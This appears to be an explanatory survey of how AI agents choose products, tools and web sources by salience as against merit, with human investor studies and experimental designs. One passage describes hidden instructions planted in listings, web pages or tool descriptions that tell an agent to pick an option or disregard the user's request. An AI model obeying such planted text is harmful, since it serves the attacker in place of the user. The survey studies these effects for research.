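# Attention-driven choice in AI agents that select products, tools and sources

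## How AI agents choose, and what choosing by salience means

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as searching the web, running software or buying something. Much of this work is choosing one of several options, for example a watch from a page of watches, a tool from a list or a web page from search results. Researchers who study attention-driven choice examine how far an agent picks an option because it serves the user better, and how far it does so because the option stands out in what the agent reads. The same question has long been studied in human shoppers and investors, who often buy what catches their eye, but it has been studied in agents for only a few years.

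### One purchase, step by step

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests shopping agents in a mock online shop. In one example, a user asks for a good fitness watch without naming any requirements, so the agent is instructed to use its judgment about what would suit a typical person. The agent opens the shop and sees eight watches in two rows of four, all real listings from Amazon. Each listing has a price, an average rating and a number of reviews. Some are also tagged "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", or carry a notice that only a few remain.

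The software around the model then takes a screenshot of the page and passes it to the model with instructions to write out its criteria, how well each watch meets them, what made the winner better and what it assumed about the user. Finally, the model calls a function named "add_to_cart", which settles the purchase.

When the model chooses a watch, it can draw only on what it learned about watches and brands in training and on its context, meaning all the text and images in front of it at that moment. It can't try the watch on. The context doesn't have to include a screenshot. Allouah and colleagues also ran the choice without a web page, giving the model a ranked list of product data as plain text. An agent that reaches a shop through a data connection instead of a browser also chooses from data like this, and one product still has to come first in the list.

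Most real purchases take more steps than this. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern as a loop. The agent receives the user's request and an observation of the current page. It takes an action (click, type, scroll, go back), the site changes, and the agent receives a new observation. Each action depends on the request and on everything the agent has observed and done so far. In the study's shop, the agent reads only the part of the page that would fit in the visible window and has to scroll to read the rest. A run ends when the agent puts something in the cart or has taken ten actions.

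The loop matters because an agent can miss a good product by never examining it. The options that a chooser examines are called its consideration set. If a watch is far down a page that the agent never scrolls, the watch is outside the set, and its price and battery life can't affect the agent's choice.

### Tools and web sources

An agent picks a tool in the same way. If a user asks it to extract the figures from a scanned invoice, for example, it may have access to thirty tools from various companies, several of which read documents. Many agents find and call such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one agent work with tools from many providers. The context holds each tool's name, a short description and a list of the inputs it takes, together called the tool metadata. The model compares these entries and calls one of the tools. The tool's code is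 not in the context, so a description's claim of fast and accurate extraction is almost the only evidence of speed or accuracy available when the model chooses.

When an agent selects web sources, the request is a question. A generative search engine is a service that answers questions using web pages. It sends one or more queries, gets back a list of pages with titles and extracts, and puts some of that text in the model's context. The model then writes an answer that relies on a handful of the pages and cites them. A citation is the equivalent of a purchase here, because the cited publishers' accounts reach the user and the others mostly don't.

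Choosing a product differs from choosing a tool or a source. A shopper can return a watch, but a user may never learn that the agent had a choice of tools. A shopper also usually needs only one watch, while an answer can cite five pages. In all three cases, though, somebody else wrote the text that the model compares, and the model has limited means of checking it.

### Merit, salience and the counterfactual

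Merit here means how well an option serves the user's stated goal, judged by facts relevant to that goal. If a runner asks for a watch under $100 with a long battery life, those facts include the price and the battery life. Salience is how much an option stands out through placement, wording or appearance, apart from its merit. For example, a watch is more salient in the top row of the page, or with a livelier description of the same battery. A cue is a badge, endorsement or sentence added to an option that may sway the choice.

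An agent's own explanation can't establish which of the two drove its choice. In the mock shop, the model writes out its reasons before it buys, and it may mention battery life even if it chose the product because it was in the top row. Researchers therefore usually keep every fact relevant to the user's goal fixed, change only the placement or wording, and check whether the choice changes. If it does, salience drove the choice at least in part.

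Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so the same request can end in different purchases on different runs. The comparison has to be between probabilities. Write F for the facts that bear on the goal and P for the presentation, and let p(a | F, P) be the chance that the agent chooses option a. The effect of changing the presentation from P to P′ is then

p(a | F, P′) − p(a | F, P).

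In a hypothetical test, an agent buys a certain watch in 30 of 100 runs when it sits in the bottom row and in 50 of 100 when it sits in the top row, so the move raises the purchase rate by about 20 percentage points. Measuring the effect of merit means holding P fixed, improving F (by cutting the price, say) and comparing purchase rates again. An agent can respond to both, and the interesting quantity is often how much of one it takes to offset the other.

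This definition is useful because it can be applied without knowing which watch is best. A request as vague as "a good fitness watch" may have no right answer, and Allouah and colleagues point out that shopping in general lacks objective labels for grading an agent. But if swapping two listings changes the purchase, the swap caused the change.

Deciding what belongs in F is harder. Cherep and colleagues list ten sentences that they add to product pages, grouped under authority, social proof, scarcity, negative framing and incentives. One calls the product a limited edition, which gives a typical buyer almost no information about how well it works. Another offers free shipping, which lowers what the user pays, so an agent that responds to it is responding to merit. A third states that the buyer can't return the product, which a careful human would also take into account. "Best seller" falls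 in between. If the badge is true, many people bought the product, which is weak evidence that it is decent. A result that combines such cues can therefore include responses to merit.

Position raises a similar difficulty. If a shop sorts its results by quality, first place is itself evidence of quality, and an agent that favours it is being fairly sensible. The counterfactual would still count that preference as an effect of placement, so it identifies a cause without showing whether the user is worse off. The user loses nothing when the agent picks the upper of two equally good watches, but does lose when the upper one is worse or when sellers learn that they can buy the upper place.

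### Accident, marketing and attack

The counterfactual also doesn't show whether anyone intended to influence the agent, and often no one did. A shop has to put its eight watches in some order, so one of them will be in the top left corner. Honest presentation can sway an agent unintentionally too. A seller who writes clear, complete titles because human customers like them may find that agents pick those products more often as well.

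In marketing aimed at agents, the seller deliberately writes for the model and keeps whatever wording sells, as website owners have long done for search engines. Writing content so that AI systems cite, recommend or select it more often is called generative engine optimization (GEO). The content may be entirely true. The study by Allouah and colleagues includes such a seller, a second AI agent that uses data on competitors' sales to rewrite one product's description so that the buying agents choose it more often. Cherep and colleagues describe the sentences they added in a similar way, as "not designed to attack an agent, but to influence it".

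Hidden instructions are an attack in which someone plants text in a listing, web page or tool description, often where human visitors won't notice it, that tells the model to pick a certain option or disregard the user's request. The attacker is trying to direct the model in the user's place, whereas a cue such as a badge gives the model a reason, even if a poor one, to prefer an option. The two problems need different remedies, because a model that ignored every instruction it found in a web page could still be swayed by a badge.

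Lying is a separate problem. If a seller claims ten days of battery life for a watch that lasts two, an agent may weigh the listed specifications perfectly and still buy the wrong watch because one of them is false.

### Who controls what the agent sees

Sellers write the product listings, publishers write the web pages, and tool providers write the tool metadata. But the platform, meaning the shop, the search engine or the company that runs the agent, normally decides which options reach the context and in what order.

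ChatGPT combines these layers. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI describes how merchants, including Target, Sephora, Best Buy and Wayfair, send it product data and promotions through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for connecting sellers to AI systems. According to OpenAI's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT picks products using that kind of data, other third-party content, the user's question, remembered preferences, and answers the model generated before it considered any new search results. The selection can therefore rest partly on what the model already associated with a product. OpenAI adds that not every available product will appear, and gives its own assurance that advertisements are separate from product results and that its partnerships do not influence those results.

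The platform also changes how products are presented. According to the same help page, ChatGPT may simplify a merchant's titles and descriptions, and it generates labels such as "Budget-friendly" and "Most popular", which OpenAI does not vouch for. "Budget-friendly" might mean that reviewers often mention good value, even if the product isn't the cheapest. The first price shown typically comes from the first merchant listed, and another merchant may charge less. A user who reads "Budget-friendly" as a fact about price is mistaking a cue for evidence of merit, and an agent could make the same mistake with a similar label on another site.

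An agent's choice depends first on which shops it can access. ChatGPT's shopping research feature, which compiles buying advice, reads retailers' product pages directly and cites them, and OpenAI offers merchants an allowlisting process to make their pages available to it. Retailers are split on how far to let agents in, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). An agent that can't access a shop may miss the best offer, however well it compares the others.

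### Deployment in late 2026

In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Wahba cites a Bain analysis that found AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. However, visits to US retail sites from AI rose 393% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Retailers also have their own assistants, and Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business.

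Purchases that agents complete on their own are rare but growing very fast. They made up under 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders in which an agent does everything from finding the product to paying for it, and on the company's network of merchants these ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The two figures are compatible if agents placed at most about one order in 20,000 a year earlier, assuming that Forter's merchants resemble the wider market, which is far from certain. In the week of November 23, a fifth of the agent orders on Forter's network went through a commerce protocol. Angelo's *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (2026) reports that the security company Cheq recorded a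 100-fold surge in agent traffic. Cheq's business is verifying such agents, so it benefits if the number is large.

Tools and cited sources reach users through the same products. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), and many of them use it to research and compare products. Its shopping research feature gives them answers with cited pages. ChatGPT also runs third-party software. Since March 2026, this has included a Walmart app that links to a customer's account and takes payment.

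OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, for buying inside ChatGPT, in September 2025. By March 2026 it had concluded that the first version was not flexible enough, and it let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. In November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay without access to the user's card details, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan. The user still reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

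An approval step of this kind should catch a wrong size or a surprising total. It is less likely to catch a choice driven by salience, because the user sees the watch the agent picked and would have to redo the search to see what else was on the page.

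## Attention-driven buying in people, and whether language models follow it

People also choose from a small part of what is available. The best-known evidence on what narrows their options comes from the stock market, where brokers record every purchase and sale. In *All That Glitters*, Barber and Odean (2008) proposed that individual investors mostly buy stocks that have caught their attention, and tested this on the trades of hundreds of thousands of people.

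### The search problem when buying

An investor who wants to buy a stock has thousands to choose from and can't rank them all. Barber and Odean argue that investors handle this in two stages. They first narrow the options to stocks that have caught their attention, then choose among those according to their preferences, so they don't buy a stock they never noticed, even if it is equally good. Among stocks in the news, for example, a contrarian may buy one that has fallen, while a trend follower may buy one that has risen.

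Choosing a stock to sell is much easier than choosing one to buy. At one large discount broker, the average household held 4.3 stocks and the median household 2.6, and fewer than 1% of positions were short sales (bets against a stock the investor doesn't own). An investor with so few stocks can consider each one when deciding what to sell. Attention should therefore affect buying more than selling, which makes individuals net buyers of stocks that attract attention. Many theoretical models of markets can't account for this difference because buying and selling differ in them only by a minus sign.

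Professional investors should be less prone to attention-driven buying. They have more time, screen stocks by computer, own many more stocks and often sell short, so they have less trouble than individual investors searching for stocks to buy and more trouble searching for stocks to sell. The theory also depends on there being investors like them, because someone must sell every share that an attention-driven investor buys.

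A formal model in the 2006 working paper, also by Barber and Odean and titled *All that Glitters*, makes the prediction precise. Let y be a company's latest earnings surprise, good or bad, and φ² the average of y². Attention-driven traders are expected to make m(A + y²) purchases and m(A + κy² + (1 − κ)φ²) sales. Here m scales the amount of trading, A is the part that doesn't depend on news, and κ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is how strongly attention affects selling compared with buying. Subtracting sales from purchases gives

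expected net buying = m(1 − κ)(y² − φ²).

Because y is squared, a bad surprise attracts as many buyers as a good one of the same size. Net buying is positive whenever the surprise is larger than usual, and it would be zero if attention affected selling as much as buying (κ = 1).

### What the brokerage records show

Barber and Odean studied four sets of trades from the 1990s. The first covers 78,000 households at a large discount broker, the second 14,667 accounts at a smaller discount broker with more active clients, and the third 665,533 investors at a large full-service broker. The fourth covers 43 professional money managers, classified by strategy as momentum managers (who buy what has been rising), value managers (who buy what looks cheap) or diversified managers.

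There is no direct record of what these investors noticed, so the study uses three stand-ins for attention. The first is abnormal trading volume, meaning the value of a stock's trades that day divided by its daily average over the previous 252 trading days. The second is the previous day's return, since people notice both big gains and big losses. The third is whether the company appeared in that day's Dow Jones news feed, which carried nothing about 91% of companies on an average day.

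Each day, the study sorts stocks by one of these measures and computes the buy-sell imbalance for each group of investors:

imbalance = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales).

An imbalance of +30% means 65 purchases for every 35 sales. The table gives the daily averages, in percent, from the Barber and Odean working paper.

| Stocks | Large discount broker | Full-service broker | Small discount broker | Momentum managers | Value managers | Diversified managers |
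|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% by abnormal volume | −18.2 | −25.3 | −20.5 | 14.7 | 34.6 | 12.5 |
| Highest 5% by abnormal volume | 29.5 | 19.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Worst 5% by previous day's return | 29.4 | 25.8 | 17.3 | −21.0 | 17.3 | 10.9 |
| Middling return (sixth decile) | 3.7 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 18.1 |
| Best 5% by previous day's return | 24.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 21.5 | −17.3 | 7.6 |
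| No news that day | 2.7 | −1.8 | −0.7 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| In the news that day | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Comparing the rows with each other is more informative than comparing them with zero, because customers of the large discount broker bought somewhat more often than they sold overall. All three groups of individuals were net sellers of the quietest stocks and net buyers of the busiest ones, while all three groups of managers tended to do the opposite. Individuals also bought after extreme returns in either direction. This pattern was clearest at the large discount broker and weakest at the small one, where it appeared mainly for stocks that had fallen. Momentum managers bought winners and sold losers, and value managers did the reverse, as their strategies require.

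The news measure gives the smallest differences, probably because it counts a routine press release the same as the indictment of a chief executive.

These are records of what people did, so nobody varied how much attention a stock received while holding the facts about it fixed. Heavy trading often follows news, which can change what a stock is worth, but information alone doesn't easily explain why individuals bought after both large falls and large rises. A better rival explanation is that an event might divide opinion. Optimists can then buy, while pessimists can't sell a stock they don't own, so individuals are net buyers even if attention plays no part.

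Barber and Odean tested this by looking only at trades in stocks that the investor already owned and could therefore sell. The imbalances were mostly negative, as expected, but they still rose on days with heavy volume or news. They did not rise after large gains, which fits investors' known habit of selling winners. The patterns were also similar for stocks with traded options, which give pessimists another way to bet on a fall. Limits on selling may contribute to the patterns but don't fully explain them.

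Barber and Odean report that attention-driven buying earned no superior returns. Their model predicts larger losses when attention is greater, because more uninformed orders make it easier for a better-informed trader to hide their trades. They also cite a study of the Shanghai exchange by Seasholes and Wu, in which individuals bought heavily into stocks that had just hit the daily limit on price rises. The prices fell back within ten trading days, and a small group of professionals profited by buying before the individuals did.

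In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022), Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz studied users of Robinhood, a trading app popular with beginners. They found that these users did more attention-driven trading than other retail investors, partly because of the app's features. The stocks that users bought most heavily each day lost an average of 4.7% over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for the market.

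### Attention weights on price and quality

Attention can also matter after the consideration set is fixed. In salience theory, which the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed from 2012, a feature such as price stands out, rather than a whole option, and people give that feature extra weight. If two jars of jam cost about the same but differ a lot in quality, buyers give quality more weight than they otherwise would.

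Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, write the value of an option with quality q and price p as

u = a_Q q − a_P p,

where a_Q and a_P are the attention weights. Suppose a standard jar costs $4 and scores 10 for quality, and a fancy jar costs $8 and scores 13. In a convenience store, a shopper thinks mainly about price, with a_Q = 0.8 and a_P = 1.2. The standard jar is then worth 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 and the fancy one 10.4 − 9.6 = 0.8, so the shopper takes the standard jar. In a farm shop the weights are reversed, and the standard jar is worth 12 − 3.2 = 8.8 against 15.6 − 6.4 = 9.2 for the fancy one. The shopper now takes the fancy jar, although neither jar has changed. In general, the fancy jar wins when a_Q/a_P is above 4/3, the extra price divided by the extra quality.

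The two shops come from a 2026 version of the theory, in which the surroundings determine the weights. The shopper first matches the situation to a category of past purchases, either hedonic (for pleasure) or functional (to get something done). The category then sets the weights, with quality counting for more in a hedonic purchase and price in a functional one.

The choice alone can't confirm this account, because a sticker that added 3 points to the fancy jar would also make the shopper choose it in the convenience store, without changing the weights. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the price and quality slightly and check whether the shopper's sensitivity to them has changed.

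### Twelve models choosing between cheaper and better products

Sun and colleagues ran this test on 12 language models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and smaller open models. They wrote about 140,000 questions, each a choice between the standard and premium versions of one of 100 products, such as chef's knives or fishing reels. The descriptions left out brand names and were matched in length, and each pair appeared in both orders.

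The question comes either with a neutral sentence, "I need a chef's knife", or with one of five kinds of cue, each in a hedonic and a functional version. The cues concern the reason for shopping, the type of web page, the source of the money, whether the purchase is a treat, and what the shopper is thinking about. For example, the shopper pays with a birthday gift card in the hedonic version of the money cue and from a checking account in the functional version. In both versions, the shopper keeps whatever is left over.

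Like people, every model picked the premium product more often with hedonic cues than with functional ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The "treat" cue had the largest effect, raising the premium choice rate by 248% over its functional counterpart, and the gift card had the smallest, at 36%. The models already tended to pick the premium product without any cue, so most of the gap came from functional cues making them pick it less often.

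To look for changed weights, the study raised the premium price in ten steps up to double, and separately rewrote the premium description at five slightly different levels of quality. It then fitted this regression, shown here without its controls for the product pair, cue type and option order:

ℓ = β_H H + β_R log r + β_HR H log r.

Here ℓ measures how strongly the model favours the premium product, H is 1 for a hedonic cue and 0 for a functional one, and r is either the multiplier on the premium price or the ratio of the two quality scores. β_H is the fixed amount by which a hedonic cue shifts ℓ, like the effect of the sticker in the jam example. β_HR measures whether the cue changes the response to price or quality. The theory predicts a positive β_HR for both, because a hedonic cue should weaken the negative response to price and strengthen the positive response to quality.

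This analysis needs the probabilities behind each answer, which GPT and Gemini don't provide, so it covers ten models and five cues, or 50 combinations. Of these, 26% changed in both of the predicted ways, 12% changed in both opposite ways, and 62% changed in one predicted way and one opposite way. If each direction were a coin flip, about a quarter of the combinations would match the theory, so 26% gives it no support. Individual models did not show a consistent pattern either. The cue about what the shopper is thinking made Gemma 27B less sensitive to both price and quality, and Qwen 8B more sensitive to both.

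The models still responded to merit, meaning price and quality, in the expected direction under every kind of cue. Doubling the premium product's relative price cut its choice rate by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44 points.

Sun and colleagues found better support for the theory's first step, categorizing the purchase. They showed the models eight example shopping problems, without answers, before a neutral question. The models chose the premium option on the neutral question 74% of the time when all eight examples were hedonic (buying for pleasure), compared with 49% when all eight were functional (buying for practical use). Cues also had the largest effect on products that are neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints. Something like categorization would produce both results, but other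 mechanisms might too.

More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to cues. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. GPT and Gemini were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason before answering did not reduce the effect, and it increased the effect for two of the four. This makes it harder to extend to language models any explanation that attributes human context effects to limited mental effort.

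It is unclear how worrying the cue effects are, because the cues come from the shopper rather than a seller, and several of them indicate what the shopper wants. In one functional cue, the shopper asks for "a solid replacement without overpaying", so an agent that then picks the cheaper knife is following the request. The gift card cue is a cleaner test because it doesn't indicate the shopper's goal, and it had the smallest effect. The large headline effect therefore reflects both susceptibility to framing and ordinary attention to the request. The study also didn't put the same questions to people, and takes its human benchmark from theory and earlier experiments.

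### Price charts that catch the eye

In a second experiment, which used pictures, Bini, Cong and colleagues (*Behavioral Economics of AI*, 2026) repeated a study by Bose and colleagues. People in the original study looked at a chart of a stock's past year and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in it, with the rest going into a safe bank account. Bose and colleagues calculated a "visual salience" score for each chart, which is an average of the stock's daily returns that gives more weight to the days that an algorithm predicts will draw the eye. A stock gets a high score if its gains fall in the eye-catching parts of the chart, and people invested more in stocks with high scores.

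Bini and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of three companies. They showed each model charts of 1,000 real stocks, four times per stock. The smaller models did not follow the human pattern. The coefficient on visual salience was −0.030 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and slightly negative but not statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The larger model's coefficient was higher by 0.023 for Gemini, 0.017 for Claude and 0.009 for GPT, though the GPT difference was not statistically significant.

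The study concludes that larger models depend more on visual salience, as people do. But adding the two coefficients gives about +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, −0.002 for GPT-4 and −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this measure, only Claude 3 Opus clearly favoured the eye-catching charts, and the other two showed little of the smaller models' tendency to avoid them. The study suggests that the smaller models behaved like rational investors avoiding stocks that salience had made too expensive, but they may just have been worse at reading charts.

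The result fits a wider pattern in the same paper. On six classic questions about preferences, such as how people treat gains and losses, larger and newer models gave fewer rational answers than smaller or older ones. Sun and colleagues, who tested much newer models, found no such trend with size in their shopping questions. Neither study is a safe basis for predicting how strongly a late-2026 agent responds to an eye-catching page. The experiments also have no search stage. One shows the model both products and the other shows it a single chart at a time, so attention can't affect what enters the consideration set.

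### Agents that pick stocks

The nearest counterpart to the brokerage records is the benchmark in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026). It replays three periods of the US stock market and lets an agent trade after every fifth market close. The prompt lists 56 large companies, each with its recent returns, its trading volume relative to normal, up to three recent headlines and a news score for how positive the headlines are. The agent can hold at most ten stocks. The study covers 91 runs of six models and identifies which of these features made a purchase more likely.

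One of the six models traded too little to analyse. The other five were tested with company names hidden, and four of them were also tested with names shown, which makes nine combinations. A higher news score made buying more likely in all nine. The average chance of a purchase was 3.0%, and an increase of one standard deviation in the news score added between 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Unusually high trading volume also raised buying significantly in six of the nine.

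Wang concludes that the agents "trade attention", but only the volume result closely matches Barber and Odean's. Attention-driven investors buy after bad news as well as good. The news score separates good news from bad, and an agent that prefers stocks with good news may believe, wrongly in this case, that such news predicts higher returns. The agents also distinguished between kinds of good news, which looks more like a judgment about merit than a reaction to whatever is most visible. They bought 7.9% of the stocks they didn't hold when the prompt showed good news about earnings or company forecasts, 3.3% when it showed other good news, and 1.6% otherwise.

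The agents gained nothing from their judgment. The news score had a rank correlation of 0.004 with the stocks' returns relative to the market over the next five days. In separate runs, two of the models did about as well with no headlines or with other companies' headlines as with the correct ones.

The agents showed something like the human asymmetry, since news moved their purchases but seems to have hardly affected their sales. They sold 31.4% of their holdings that had just had a bad headline, and 31.2% of the same kind of holdings when the headlines were hidden. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) looked at 409 sharp falls after bad news. A Gemini-based agent called nearly all of them overreactions, which recalls the individual investors who bought the previous day's worst performers.

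The cause must be different, though, at least in the benchmark. Barber and Odean attribute the asymmetry to the difficulty of searching thousands of stocks, but an agent with all 56 stocks in its context doesn't need to search. It might keep a stock after bad news because it predicts a recovery, or because the price data in the prompt already showed the fall.

These experiments did not test whether attention-driven search produces the same asymmetry in agents. A proper test would let an agent look up stocks one at a time from a market of thousands, give it a portfolio small enough to read in full, and vary which companies appear in the headlines it sees first. Shopping agents already face the same difficulty when buying, since they may stop searching long before they have seen every product.

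## Experiments that separate salience from merit

Experiments that separate salience from merit change how the options are presented and hold the relevant facts fixed. They differ mainly in how much the researchers know about the merit of the options. In the simplest design, every option is a copy of the same listing. In the most demanding, the researchers have tested every option beforehand and know which ones work.

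### Identical and nearly identical options

An experimenter can show an agent several copies of one listing and count how often it picks each position. Since the copies are equally good, an agent that ignores position should pick each one about equally often. If the copies carry labels, the experimenter also has to shuffle the labels across positions, since a model might favour the letter A. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) checked for this by replacing the letters A to D with arbitrary two-character codes. A Qwen model choosing between images still picked the first one 51.8% of the time, against 27.8% for a random choice.

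Testing position with identical listings is easy, but it tends to make position look more important than it is. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), one small model chose the first of two identical tool listings 72 percentage points more often than the second. The gap was 47 points when the listings were equivalent but not identical, and zero when a stated limit meant that only one tool could handle the request. Position was therefore largely a tie-breaker for this model.

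In a dominance test, one of several otherwise identical options is better on a single attribute, so there is a right answer. Allouah and colleagues showed shopping agents eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper, or had an average rating 0.1 stars higher. The instructions didn't mention price or ratings, but a shopper has no obvious reason to pay more for the same thing. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model bought one of the other seven listings. An agent choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

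| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These figures come from the tables in the October 2025 version of the paper; the introduction gives a slightly different figure, 16%, for GPT-4.1 on ratings. Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated option about four times as often as its predecessor. All seven models are old by late 2026 standards, and the study did not include models that reason at length before answering.

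When the models failed, they gave three kinds of explanation. In some, the model treated all eight listings as identical. In others, it identified the best listing but bought another without giving a reason. In the rest, it dismissed the best listing, for example by calling the lower price a display error or by preferring the "standard" price. This third kind isn't absurd, because a listing slightly cheaper than seven exact copies would look odd in a real shop.

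A failure in this test also doesn't show what drew the agent to the listing it bought, unless the experimenter checks whether the wrong purchases cluster in certain positions. Passing shows only that the agent notices a difference when there is just one, whereas real listings differ in many ways at once.

### Randomized attributes and the conditional logit

An experimenter can study choices among real products by varying all their features at random and separating the effects afterwards. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the results page for each of eight product categories. On every page they shuffled the eight products, put "Sponsored" tags on one to four of them, and gave an "Overall Pick" tag and a low-stock notice to two of the others. They also multiplied each price by a random factor (between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time), moved each rating up or down by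 as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, and changed the number of reviews. Because all these changes were random, better products were no more likely than worse ones to receive a tag.

The study then fitted a conditional logit, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature adds to an option's chance of being the one the agent picks. It gives product j on page i an attractiveness of

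U_ij = β_pos · x_ij + Σ_t β_t T_tij + β_price ln(price_ij) + β_rating rating_ij + β_reviews ln(reviews_ij) + θ_j + ε_ij.

- x_ij records the product's position, with a 0 or 1 for the top row and for each of the first three columns. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline, and β_pos holds one coefficient for each of the others.
- T_tij is 1 if the product carries tag t (sponsored, overall pick or low stock) and 0 if not.
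- The next three terms cover price, rating and number of reviews. The logarithms mean that the model responds to percentage changes in price and reviews, so that a $5 discount matters more on toothpaste than on a washing machine.
- θ_j is the constant appeal of the product itself, including its brand, picture and description.
- ε_ij is random variation from one choice to the next.

Write V_ij for U_ij without the random part. The standard assumption about the distribution of ε then gives

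P(agent picks j on page i) = exp(V_ij) / Σ_k exp(V_ik),

where the sum runs over all eight products. A coefficient of β multiplies a product's odds by exp(β). For example, suppose that a badge has a coefficient of 1 and that an agent buys a certain lamp 10% of the time without it. The odds rise from 1/9 to 2.72/9, or about 0.30, so the agent now buys the lamp 23% of the time.

The formula assumes that the ratio of two products' chances, exp(V_a − V_b), doesn't depend on what else is on the page. That is doubtful if an agent stops reading halfway down, or if a near-copy of one watch takes sales mainly from that watch. A single price coefficient also can't show whether a badge makes the agent less sensitive to price, a kind of change that salience theory predicts. And the coefficients don't show whether the user ended up with a worse product.

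### Options with a known best answer

Measuring harm takes a request with a checkable answer, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. The experimenter builds two versions of the same shop. Both have the same products, facts and best answer, but only one has the rankings, badges or other cues under study. The plain version is the matched control. If R is the share of runs in which the agent buys the best product, the damage from the cues is

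Δ = R(plain) − R(with cues).

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) used this design in nine mock marketplaces. The shops promoted products chosen at random from all but the best, so among those products prominence was unrelated to quality. The control is necessary because an agent that buys the wrong laptop in both versions is failing at the task rather than being steered.

When neither of two products is better, counterbalancing can also separate salience from merit. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) nudged two equal groups of agents toward different sets of products and gave a third group no nudge. Any real advantage of one set cancels out across the two nudged groups, so agents that ignore the nudge should pick the nudged products half the time.

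These designs all measure merit by what the listing states. An experimenter can measure the merit of software tools better by running them. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran ten tools for fetching Amazon data on 30 products before any agent chose among them, so they knew which of 360 questions each tool could answer. A random choice of tool would answer 28% of the questions, and the best possible choice would answer 98%. An agent's score between those limits measures how well it chooses, regardless of the claims in the tools' descriptions. This is the strongest of the designs, but it suits software tools better than consumer products.

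### When following rank is sensible

These experiments are hard to interpret mainly because rank and endorsements are often real evidence. Suppose a shop's ranking puts the better of two watches first 70% of the time. An agent that knows nothing else about the watches should buy the first one, and will be right 70% of the time. If an experimenter now shuffles the page without telling the agent, it will keep buying whichever watch is listed first. The experimenter will find a large position effect, but the habit behind it serves users well in the real shop.

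The habit becomes a mistake when it outweighs stronger evidence. Suppose the descriptions favour the second watch at odds of 4 to 1, while the ranking favours the first at 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7 in favour of the second watch, which gives it a 63% chance of being better. An agent that still buys the first watch is giving rank too much weight.

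Badges raise the same problem. In the mock shop, the experimenters assigned "Overall Pick" tags at random, so the tags carried no information, but the agents could not know this. A strong response to the tag therefore measures how much agents trust such endorsements. Responding this way is an error only if the agent knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the tag is worthless. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that ending a search after a few acceptable products is reasonable when the first results are an unbiased sample, but a liability when the shop decides what comes first.

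An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by telling the agent that the order is random. Allouah and colleagues did something similar when they told agents not to let position influence them, but they didn't say that position was uninformative. The agents still preferred the top row. Another method is to state one fact in two ways. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave one product the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The sentences contain the same information, so if agents consistently prefer the product with the first sentence, they are responding to its wording. A claim like "chosen by over 10,000 customers" also adds information, so the choices alone can't show how much of the response is due to wording.

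### What choice rates hide

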